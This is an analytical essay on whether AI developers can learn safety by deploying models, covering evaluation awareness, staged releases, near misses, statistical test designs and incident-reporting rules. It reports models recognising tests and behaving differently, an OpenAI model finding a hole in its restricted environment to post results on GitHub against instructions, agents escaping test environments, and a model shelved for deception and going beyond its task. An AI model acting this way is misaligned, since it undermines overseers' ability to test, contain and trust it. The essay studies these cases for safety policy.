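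*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the risk from each prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. If the original gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the less safe version once in 100, then 1,000 samples from the less safe version will contain about ten harmful answers, while 1,000 from the original would almost certainly contain none. To correct for this higher rate, the method weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it divided by how likely the less safe version was. This estimates the risk from a prompt the developer already has, but doesn't supply the prompts that real people will send.

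### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods could mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This is the best argument for learning from real use, because if a model doesn't believe a test is real, a developer can't use that test to find out how it acts when it believes the consequences are real.

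The 96 per cent figure is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how often the model raises the possibility with real customers. If it does so almost as often, it has not learned to tell the two settings apart. Even when the model considers the possibility, its behaviour may not change.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. The blogger peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* and calls it very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a tempting task 34 per cent of the time, but 7 per cent of the time when a line at the start said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2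 in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model look safer or by how much.

A model's written output does not reliably show whether it has identified a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

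Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks, and needs records of real use to measure the gap.

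But those records can come from an earlier model. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a detector to pick out tests, it flagged at least 98.9 per cent of the material from every set of conventional tests, but 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones. For ordinary chat, a company that already has a product on the market can therefore observe fairly natural behaviour from its next model without releasing it.

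Agents are harder to test this way, because a replay would have to reproduce the files, websites and programs that the agent used. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using its coding agent. When the simulation also had a copy of the original code and other aids, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

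Old records are least useful when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, because they contain no requests for that kind of help. Some real-world use is then hard to avoid if the failures are to be found, though how much is needed is an open question.

### Starting with a few users

A developer can observe real use among its own staff, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, or among a small group of customers it monitors closely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring internal use alongside fixed tests, replayed conversations and adversarial audits.

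The size of a release determines how much harm accumulates before a repair. Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in 100 million conversations, and the developer notices the first case and needs 30 days to fix the cause. With 100 million conversations a day, the first case comes after about a day, and about 30 more follow before the fix. With 1 per cent of those users, the first case takes about 100 days to appear, but on average only 0.3 more follow. The smaller release prevents nearly all the later cases but not the first, and it delays discovery of the fault by about three months.

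Staff use alone would probably miss a fault this rare. If 5,000 employees each had 20 conversations a day, they would take nearly three years, on average, to encounter it. Employees are also unlikely to include 14-year-olds, fraudsters or many people having a psychotic episode. A small public release reaches more of these people, but it reveals faults only if the developer checks for the right signs, which OpenAI failed to do in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

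Internal use isn't always contained, either. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the long-running model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to the company's Slack. The task came from a public project whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. No one was hurt, but a model that publishes a training method against instructions could also publish something dangerous.

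### How medicine does it

Drug regulators require trials before sale and monitoring afterwards, and companies can't substitute the monitoring for the trials. A typical medicine reaches the market after tests on a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, so rarer reactions are often discovered in ordinary use.

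RotaShield, a vaccine to protect infants against a stomach virus called rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported enough cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction for officials to suspend its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Researchers later estimated the risk at about one in 10,000. Because of what was learned after RotaShield's release, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants before releasing theirs.

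Learning about the harms of drugs and vaccines after their release relied on arrangements that AI products usually lack. American drug companies must report serious unexpected reactions to the regulator, generally within 15 days. The regulator combines reports from different companies and can stop sales. Prescription and vaccination records show roughly how many people were exposed, and health records allow a comparison with similar people who weren't. The product also stays the same from year to year. Among AI products, driverless cars come closest, with compulsory crash reports and recalls. Chatbot companies mostly choose which failures to count and publish, and they may change the model before the count is finished.

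Doctors report only a minority of drug side effects. But a patient who reacts badly to a drug often returns to a doctor who knows what they took, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never mention the chatbot to anyone.

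## Does the argument hold when one failure could be catastrophic?

Doctors could learn from RotaShield because most of the affected infants recovered, the bowel obstruction was unusual enough to report, and it happened often enough to produce a cluster of cases within a year. The next rotavirus vaccines were also similar enough to RotaShield that their makers knew what to look for.

The deploy-to-learn claim relies on the same conditions. Failures must be survivable, visible, frequent enough to study, and similar to the next system's failures. The medicines assistant's wrong doses mostly meet these conditions, but two kinds of catastrophe may not. In catastrophic misuse, someone uses a model to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. In loss of control, a model acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it.

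### Testing the four conditions

A company can learn from one wrong dose how to prevent hundreds more, but the lessons of a failure that nobody can recover from come too late to be used. OpenAI accepts that AI failures could range up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

Some misuse is reversible. A hospital can usually restore its computers after a cyberattack, but an engineered virus would keep spreading after the developer had closed the attacker's account. A developer can also withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded. Mowshowitz therefore thinks developers can responsibly be much more aggressive in releasing hosted models.

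Both kinds of catastrophe can be hard to detect. Someone planning an attack can split the work into innocent-looking questions, and the harm may appear months later with nothing to connect it to the model. In loss of control, the model may hide the failure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes a researcher who says that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If developers penalise every bad act they detect, detections may fall to zero either because the model has stopped misbehaving or because it has learned which acts they notice.

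Catastrophes are also too rare to study. Ten major releases without one would show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk per release is below about 26 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent per release, a developer would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten releases without a catastrophe, and would then face an 18 per cent chance of at least one over the next ten.

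A new model is least similar to earlier ones when it gains a dangerous ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The argument holds best for cyberattacks, where there are many small failures to learn from before a large one. It is much weaker for engineered pandemics and for a model that deceives its overseers.

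### What near misses can predict

Developers can study near misses before a catastrophe happens. These are events that could have caused severe harm but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a real intrusion, but it was also a near miss because it could have led to something worse. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards for a test and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

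Near misses are informative when they have the same causes as the severe event. A car that stops a metre short of a pedestrian may have braked late for the same reason as a car that hits one. But at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, a low rate of personal injuries had reassured managers, although preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent explosions.

The rate of severe events equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that one turns severe (counting the severe events among the near misses). A fall in near misses is therefore good news only if that chance stays about the same. Suppose a lab's models try to escape their test environment 1,000 times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds undetected. Training then removes 90 per cent of the attempts, mostly the clumsy ones. If one in 50 of the remaining 100 succeeds undetected, the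 lab can truthfully report 90 per cent fewer attempts even though undetected escapes have doubled from one a year to two.

Near misses can also make a set of safeguards look more independent than it is. Suppose an isolated environment, a monitor and an off switch each stop 90 per cent of escape attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose one attempt in 100 comes from a model that has worked out how to defeat all three. Each safeguard still stops 89.1 per cent of attempts, a difference few tests would detect. But all three now fail together about 11 times as often.

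People can misread data even when it gives good warning of a disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets on several flights. The presidential commission on the accident found damage on all four flights with the seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. *Challenger* launched in much colder weather than any of those flights. The earlier damage was a good predictor of the disaster, but managers had treated each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

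OpenAI now deliberately produces some near misses by having teams of its models try to break out of their test environments or reach the internet. These exercises avoid waiting for an accident, but they can reveal only the escape methods that the attacking models both find and use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's central control system also stops the output of its most advanced research models if the system itself becomes unavailable, a sensible precaution against several safeguards failing together.

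EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, nobody outside the company can tell whether escapes are becoming rarer.

### The case for continuing to release

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that withholding a model can increase the risk. Its main concern is a model that automates AI research inside a company. If that model has the wrong goals, it may build a more capable successor that shares them. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene.

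The essay gives several reasons to doubt that a final safety check would stop such a successor. The model might fake good behaviour in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competition would push its developer to release something so useful. It might also escape, or someone might steal and release it.

A smaller gap between internal and public models would let more people see what AI can do while they can still respond. Outside researchers could study the best systems and use them for safety work, and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI also argues for this kind of gradual exposure because society needs time to adapt.

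More people could also use the models for defence. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI may give those protecting computer systems a temporary advantage. The argument is strong for software, since one defender who finds a flaw can help fix it for everyone. It is weaker for biology, because protection against a new virus can't be sent to everyone like a software update. According to the essay, biology probably does favour attackers more than software does, but refusing dangerous biological requests harms defenders less than refusing requests about hacking.

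The essay also concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the near term. It describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear and the long-term effect as likely bad, because a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public could catch defenders unprepared. The biggest concern it raises about releasing models is that competitors could use them to speed up their own AI research.

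This is a good argument for releasing a model rather than using it intensively in secret, but it supports only part of the deploy-to-learn claim. A company that delays public release could also slow its internal use, and the essay recommends against delay unless the company does so. The essay offers little evidence that failures among users would teach developers how to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why the lessons may stop working

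Mowshowitz expects AI progress to include "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the danger. He thinks failures will probably become much more dangerous at about the same time as safety methods stop working, because greater capability causes both. Developers can learn a lot about models that can't fool their monitors by observing them, but the first model that can fool its monitor may also be the first whose escape would be catastrophic.

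He adds that anyone who waits to see harm before responding to exponential progress will respond too late. This is true even without a sudden jump. If a capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, the capability will be eight times as great by the time the safeguard is ready.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would stop before that point. They propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Developers could still learn from the systems people already use, but they couldn't use those lessons to justify building much more capable ones. The proposal depends on verification, because neither country trusts the other to comply.

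OpenAI says that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", but in 2025 it did not claim that ordinary public use was the right way to learn about every system. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" and that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. In such cases, it might test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself.

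Part of the disagreement is about how long it would take to learn enough by other means. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement.

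### What developers held back in 2026

In 2026, developers became less willing to let the public discover the faults of their strongest models. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Those organisations would use the model to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, according to the newsletter *AI 172: The First Fable*, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards.

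Anthropic apparently still expected to learn from outsiders, but wanted defenders to have access first. *Beware delaying public deployment* criticises this delay, arguing that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that limited access gives up most of the benefits of a public release. A few well-chosen organisations may provide much of the benefit for finding software flaws, but they reveal much less than a public release would about how ordinary people, or criminals, will use a model.

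OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's own conduct. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

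OpenAI had caught a familiar kind of fault before release and did not rely on later monitoring and repairs to make up for it. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had not given up on iterative deployment, but it had raised the standard a model must meet before the public uses it.

Anthropic next delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic was acting on a forecast of danger. This is close to the attitude OpenAI had associated with a "discontinuous world".

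The delay may matter more as a precedent than for the time it gains. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Unlike a delayed release, the wait restricts the internal use that the AI Futures essay describes as most dangerous.

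Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require would delay it by about two months. Lifland supports both but would prefer a longer wait.

How much Anthropic could learn in 14 days depends on who is using the model. At the invented rate used earlier, 100,000 staff conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 100 million conversations would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of appearing in that time. In a public service with 100 million conversations a day, the fault would appear about 14 times, but some of those occurrences could cause the harm that the wait is meant to prevent.

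Some staff at both companies doubt that any such precaution is enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep frontier models inside the companies and sell narrower products based on them, much like the alternatives OpenAI listed in 2025.

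Keeping a model internal would make public misuse harder, but its developer could no longer discover unexpected faults through ordinary users' conversations. Keeping it internal would also do little to prevent loss of control if the model were still helping to build its successors. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Amodei says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could examine how Anthropic uses a model that the public never sees, and check whether the safeguards work as the company describes.

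## What findings would show that deploying to learn does not work?

A defender of deploying to learn can explain almost any safety record. They can say that the system was safe if few failures appear after a release, or that the developer learned from the release if many do. They can attribute a rise in reported failures to better detection, and a repeated failure to a different cause. Altman gave this kind of explanation when he described the 2026 break-ins as part of a learning process. Any of these explanations may be true on a given occasion, but if someone accepts all of them in advance, no safety record could change their mind.

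Under the rules of probability, few failures and many failures can't both count as support for the claim that deploying to learn works. Suppose an observer gives the claim a 60 per cent chance of being true, and thinks next year is equally likely to bring few failures or many. If few failures would raise the observer's confidence to 80 per cent, many failures must lower it to 40 per cent, because the two later figures have to average to today's 60 per cent (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60).

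Defenders of deploying to learn can fairly argue that a bad first year is to be expected, because developers need failures to learn from, and that later years should be much better. The tests therefore have to measure what happens after the failures, and the developer has to commit to the expected results before seeing the actual ones.

It is also easy to check whether a count rose only because detection improved. Suppose reviewers at the medicines company found 30 real wrong doses last year and 36 this year, and that before each review somebody had secretly added 100 known wrong doses to the conversations. If the reviewers caught 30 of the planted errors last year and 60 this year, the real totals were about 100 and 60, so wrong doses fell by about 40 per cent even though the reviewers found more of them. If they caught 30 planted errors both times, wrong doses increased.

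### Six predictions that could fail

| Prediction | Measure | Data needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known failures seldom return after repair | Repeats per encounter with the situation that caused them | Encounters before and after, repair dates | More than one repaired serious failure in ten returns within a year |
| 2. New types of serious failure grow rarer | First-of-a-kind serious failures per unit of exposure | A fixed list of types, exposure | No decline over three equal blocks of exposure |
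| 3. Harm falls under fixed conditions | Failures weighted by severity, per unit of exposure | Severity and exposure for each condition | No fall, after enough exposure to detect a halving |
| 4. More data brings more safety, other things equal | Serious failures of models trained on different amounts of deployment data | Models that are otherwise identical | Doubling the data makes no difference |
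| 5. Repairs carry over to the next generation | Share of repaired failures that the next generation repeats | An archive of incidents, results by version | The next generation repeats more than one in ten |
| 6. Release beats equal effort without release | Harm prevented by lessons that only use could teach, minus harm done while learning | Testers' predictions from before the release, budgets, harm to users | Testers had predicted most of the failures, or learning did more harm than it prevented |

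The thresholds are suggestions, and a developer could defend others if it chose them in advance. One narrow miss would be weak evidence against the claim. If the claim were true and each of six independent predictions had a 5 per cent chance of failing by bad luck, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one would fail.

The deploy-to-learn claim combines four statements, and a failed prediction helps show which one is wrong. Predictions 1 and 5 test whether developers repair what they find, and predictions 2 to 4 test whether serious harm falls. A company could pass all five and still fail the sixth if it could have learned the same things from testers without anyone being hurt.

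Two of the five kinds of Waymo fault with repairs old enough to judge, the school-bus and construction-zone faults, recurred after they were repaired. That is a bad result by the one-in-ten standard, although five is a small sample.

**New types of fault** would become rarer even if the developer repaired nothing, because each type counts as new only the first time it appears, so a decline is weak evidence of learning. A flat rate is stronger evidence against learning, since it suggests that there are very many rare faults or that updates keep adding more.

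A fair test compares failure rates under the same conditions, because a change in conditions can hide an improvement. Suppose a taxi fleet drives 80 per cent of its miles on easy streets, with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and 20 per cent on hard streets, with 1.0. Its overall rate is 0.6. A year later both rates have fallen by 10 per cent, but half the miles are now on hard streets, so the overall rate has risen to 0.675. Applying the new rates to the old mix of streets gives 0.54, which is 10 per cent below the original rate. The test also needs to count serious failures separately, because a fall in mild ones could hide a rise in serious ones.

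Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle whether more deployment data makes a system safer. One company could settle it by training the same model on a quarter, half and all of its deployment data, then testing each version on serious incidents left out of the training data.

Before releasing a next-generation model, the developer reruns its archive of fixed failures on it, then counts how often the same failures occur in the first months of use. It needs both measurements because OpenAI's tests on hard prompts predicted changes in real use little better than guessing.

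To compare what release reveals with what testing reveals, testers could write down the serious failures they expect before a release and seal the list. Suppose 20 serious failures appear in the first year and 17 were on the list. Deployment would have revealed only three that testing had missed, and the company would have to show that learning about those three prevented more harm than its users suffered in the meantime. The list needs a maximum length and specific entries, since an entry such as "the model may give bad advice" would cover almost anything.

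### Designs that separate learning from luck

In a staggered release, the developer gives an update to some cities or users first, chosen at random, and compares them with the rest over the same weeks, so weather, holidays and news affect both groups. Randomising by city requires more cities than most driverless services have. With four cities, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the update first, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in six. With six cities, there are 20 ways to choose three, which lowers that chance to 5 per cent. A company with fewer cities can randomise individual cars, or switch cars between versions from day to day.

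A held-back group stays on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. This design is suited to detecting harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which a two-week rollout would miss.

If the developer has already updated everyone, the best remaining option is an interrupted time series. The analyst estimates the level and trend of the failure rate before the repair, extends the trend forward, and compares it with what happened. Timing can make a useless repair look good, because companies tend to act after bad months. If a failure happens four times a month on average and the company repairs it after a month with eight, the next month will probably have about four even if the repair did nothing. Leaving out the month that prompted the repair removes much of this bias. The analyst can also track a failure that the repair couldn't have affected.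 If cars pass fewer stopped school buses after a repair but also run fewer red lights, the cause may be lighter traffic.

All these designs depend on registering the failure classes in advance. A suitable class would be "the car passes a school bus with its lights flashing", regardless of the cause. The January 2026 incident in Austin would then count as a recurrence, even though a remote assistant's wrong answer caused it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and proposed a working definition that includes near misses. One company's record can be tested without a consensus definition, as long as the company can't change the definition it uses partway through the test.

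Replaying old incidents on new versions usually takes the fewest resources of any design, and it puts nobody at risk if the simulations are properly isolated. The developer runs each incident many times on both the old and the new version. If the old version doesn't fail in the replay, the replay is missing something, and the new version's success is weak evidence that it is safer. Engineers also shouldn't see all the incidents beforehand, or they may fix only those. Even if the new version handles 60 varied scenes without a failure, its failure rate in similar scenes could still be 5 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

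### How many miles a fair test needs

Suppose a fleet has 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's rate up to December 2025, and its developer believes that repairs have halved that rate. The fleet drives M million miles before the repairs and M million after. If the developer is right, the expected number of serious crashes is 0.02M before the repairs and 0.01M after, a difference of 0.01M.

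The variance of a random count is about equal to its average, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.03M). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the chance of detection). Solving 0.01M = 2.8 × √(0.03M) gives M ≈ 2,350.

The developer therefore needs about 2.35 billion miles before the repairs and another 2.35 billion after, with about 47 serious crashes in the first period and 24 in the second. If the starting rate is r serious crashes per million miles, detecting a halving takes about 47/r million miles in each period. The table applies this to Waymo, which drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and reportedly plans a fleet five times as large.

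| Type of crash | Rate per million miles | Miles needed in each period | Time for both periods, early 2026 pace | With five times the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 70 million | 8 months | 2 months |
| Airbag | 0.29 | 160 million | 19 months | 4 months |
| Serious injury | 0.02 | 2.35 billion | 23 years | 5 years |

Smaller improvements take far longer to confirm. If the repairs cut serious crashes by a fifth, each period would need almost 18 billion miles.

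Serious crashes are so rare that a flat rate over 200 million miles shows almost nothing about whether repairs work. But Waymo's fleet is already large enough to test for a halving of injury crashes within a year, so a developer can't claim that every outcome is too rare to measure.

Chat services accumulate exposure much faster. For a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations, each group would need 4.7 billion conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could split its users into two equal groups and finish in 94 days, if staff noticed every failure. If they noticed one in ten, the comparison would take more than two and a half years.

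### What developers would have to publish

Outside researchers would need to know how much the system was used in each period, broken down by place and conditions, and have a record of each serious failure with its severity and the software version involved. They would also need the date of each repair and an estimate of how many failures the developer misses. No current reporting rule requires all of this.

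American federal rules cover crashes in the most detail. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a driverless crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report most crashes with lesser property damage monthly. The order doesn't require them to report mileage. It also covers only crashes, so they don't have to report under it when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the driving system's version and the crash description confidential.

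Those descriptions are often incomplete. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them, and some companies had redacted the whole text. Jang found that at least 18 per cent of descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid complete redactions and to require companies to report mileage by month, place and whether a person was supervising the car.

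The 2025 order also made trends harder to follow. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the previous version required companies to confirm each month in which they had nothing to report. The 2025 order dropped that requirement, so an outsider can't tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to report.

California now collects much of what the federal order leaves out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let police issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires robotaxi companies to report each car's driverless miles every quarter. After an incident, the department can also demand the software version, a list of all similar incidents and a description of the remedy.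 The department could then calculate the rate of school-bus violations before and after a repair, if it also asked how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered.

For chat models and agents, the rules focus on individual incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The reports must include the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, an analysis of the cause and any related pattern of near misses, but they don't have to say how much people used the model.

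The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Commission has already drafted guidance on how providers of these systems should report serious incidents to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes.

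California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report should include a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

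| Rule | Exposure | Severity | Version | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | No | Yes | Yes, but may be confidential | No |
| California driverless-car rules | Yes, quarterly | Yes | On request | On request |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | No | Yes | Model involved | Company's response |
| California SB 53 | No | In a short description | No | No |

A regulator with only the last two kinds of report could learn a lot about why particular failures happened, but couldn't work out whether such failures were becoming rarer.

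### Three objections

Cost is a weak objection to reporting. NHTSA estimates that companies spend a combined 19,208 hours a year complying with its crash-reporting order, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Companies also already count miles and conversations for their own purposes. Training a second large model without deployment data for comparison would be much more expensive, but a developer could run the comparison on smaller models.

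A second objection is that conditions never stay fixed. Cars enter new cities, users find new purposes for chatbots, and attackers change their methods. Random assignment accounts for much of this, because both groups face the same changes. Applying the new failure rates to the old mix of conditions accounts for some of the rest. Neither method works well for attackers, who may learn from one group how to attack the other. To measure resistance to attack, the developer can test each version against a fixed set of old attacks and against new experts given a fixed number of hours, and report the two results separately.

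The third and most serious objection is that holding back a repair may leave people exposed to a danger the developer knows how to remove. In the 94-day chat test, the half of users without the repair would suffer about 47 serious failures, compared with 24 in the other half. If the repair works, about 23 people would suffer a serious failure they could have avoided.

If good evidence already shows that a repair works, the developer should give it to everyone. Often nobody knows whether it works, as with Waymo's first school-bus repair. If the repair makes things worse, the group that has not received it is safer. Many updates reach users gradually anyway, so randomising the order need not delay anybody's repair. The developer can check the results at set intervals and end the test early if one group is clearly doing worse. If a single failure could kill many people, replay and isolated testing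 are the only defensible designs.

### When to stop

A failed prediction should change what the developer does next, and the developer should decide how before the results arrive. Five rules follow from the predictions.

1. If a repaired serious failure returns, the developer withdraws the system from the situations where it happens. An outside body decides when it can go back.
2. If serious failures exceed a number set in advance, the developer stops expanding and reduces exposure until it finds the cause.
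3. If new types of serious failure don't become rarer over three equal blocks of exposure, the system gets no new cities, users or abilities.
4. If the next generation repeats too many repaired failures in replay, the developer doesn't release it.
5. If testers had predicted most of the serious failures that users suffered, the next release needs longer testing and a smaller first group.

The California DMV already has the legal power to apply the first rule. Its regulations let it limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car, without suspending the whole permit. It lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the problem is gone. The regulations don't specify how much data that takes, but the 3/n rule could supply a figure. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 100, a company would need to record about 300 different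 closures with no entries. Supervised cars could collect that record on real roads.

Under the second rule, a developer whose fleet normally has two serious crashes per 100 million miles might stop expanding after six or more in that distance. It would then have only a 1.7 per cent chance of stopping because of bad luck. But if the cars became three times as dangerous, it would stop only 55 per cent of the time. Stopping after five or more crashes would raise that to 71 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Because even a large deterioration can go undetected for 100 million miles, the developer also needs triggers based on more frequent events that share the same causes, such as near misses with pedestrians.

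None of these triggers comes early enough to prevent an irreversible failure. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, the trigger has to be something the developer can observe before release, such as a dangerous ability that appears in testing or an escape attempt that gets past even one safeguard.
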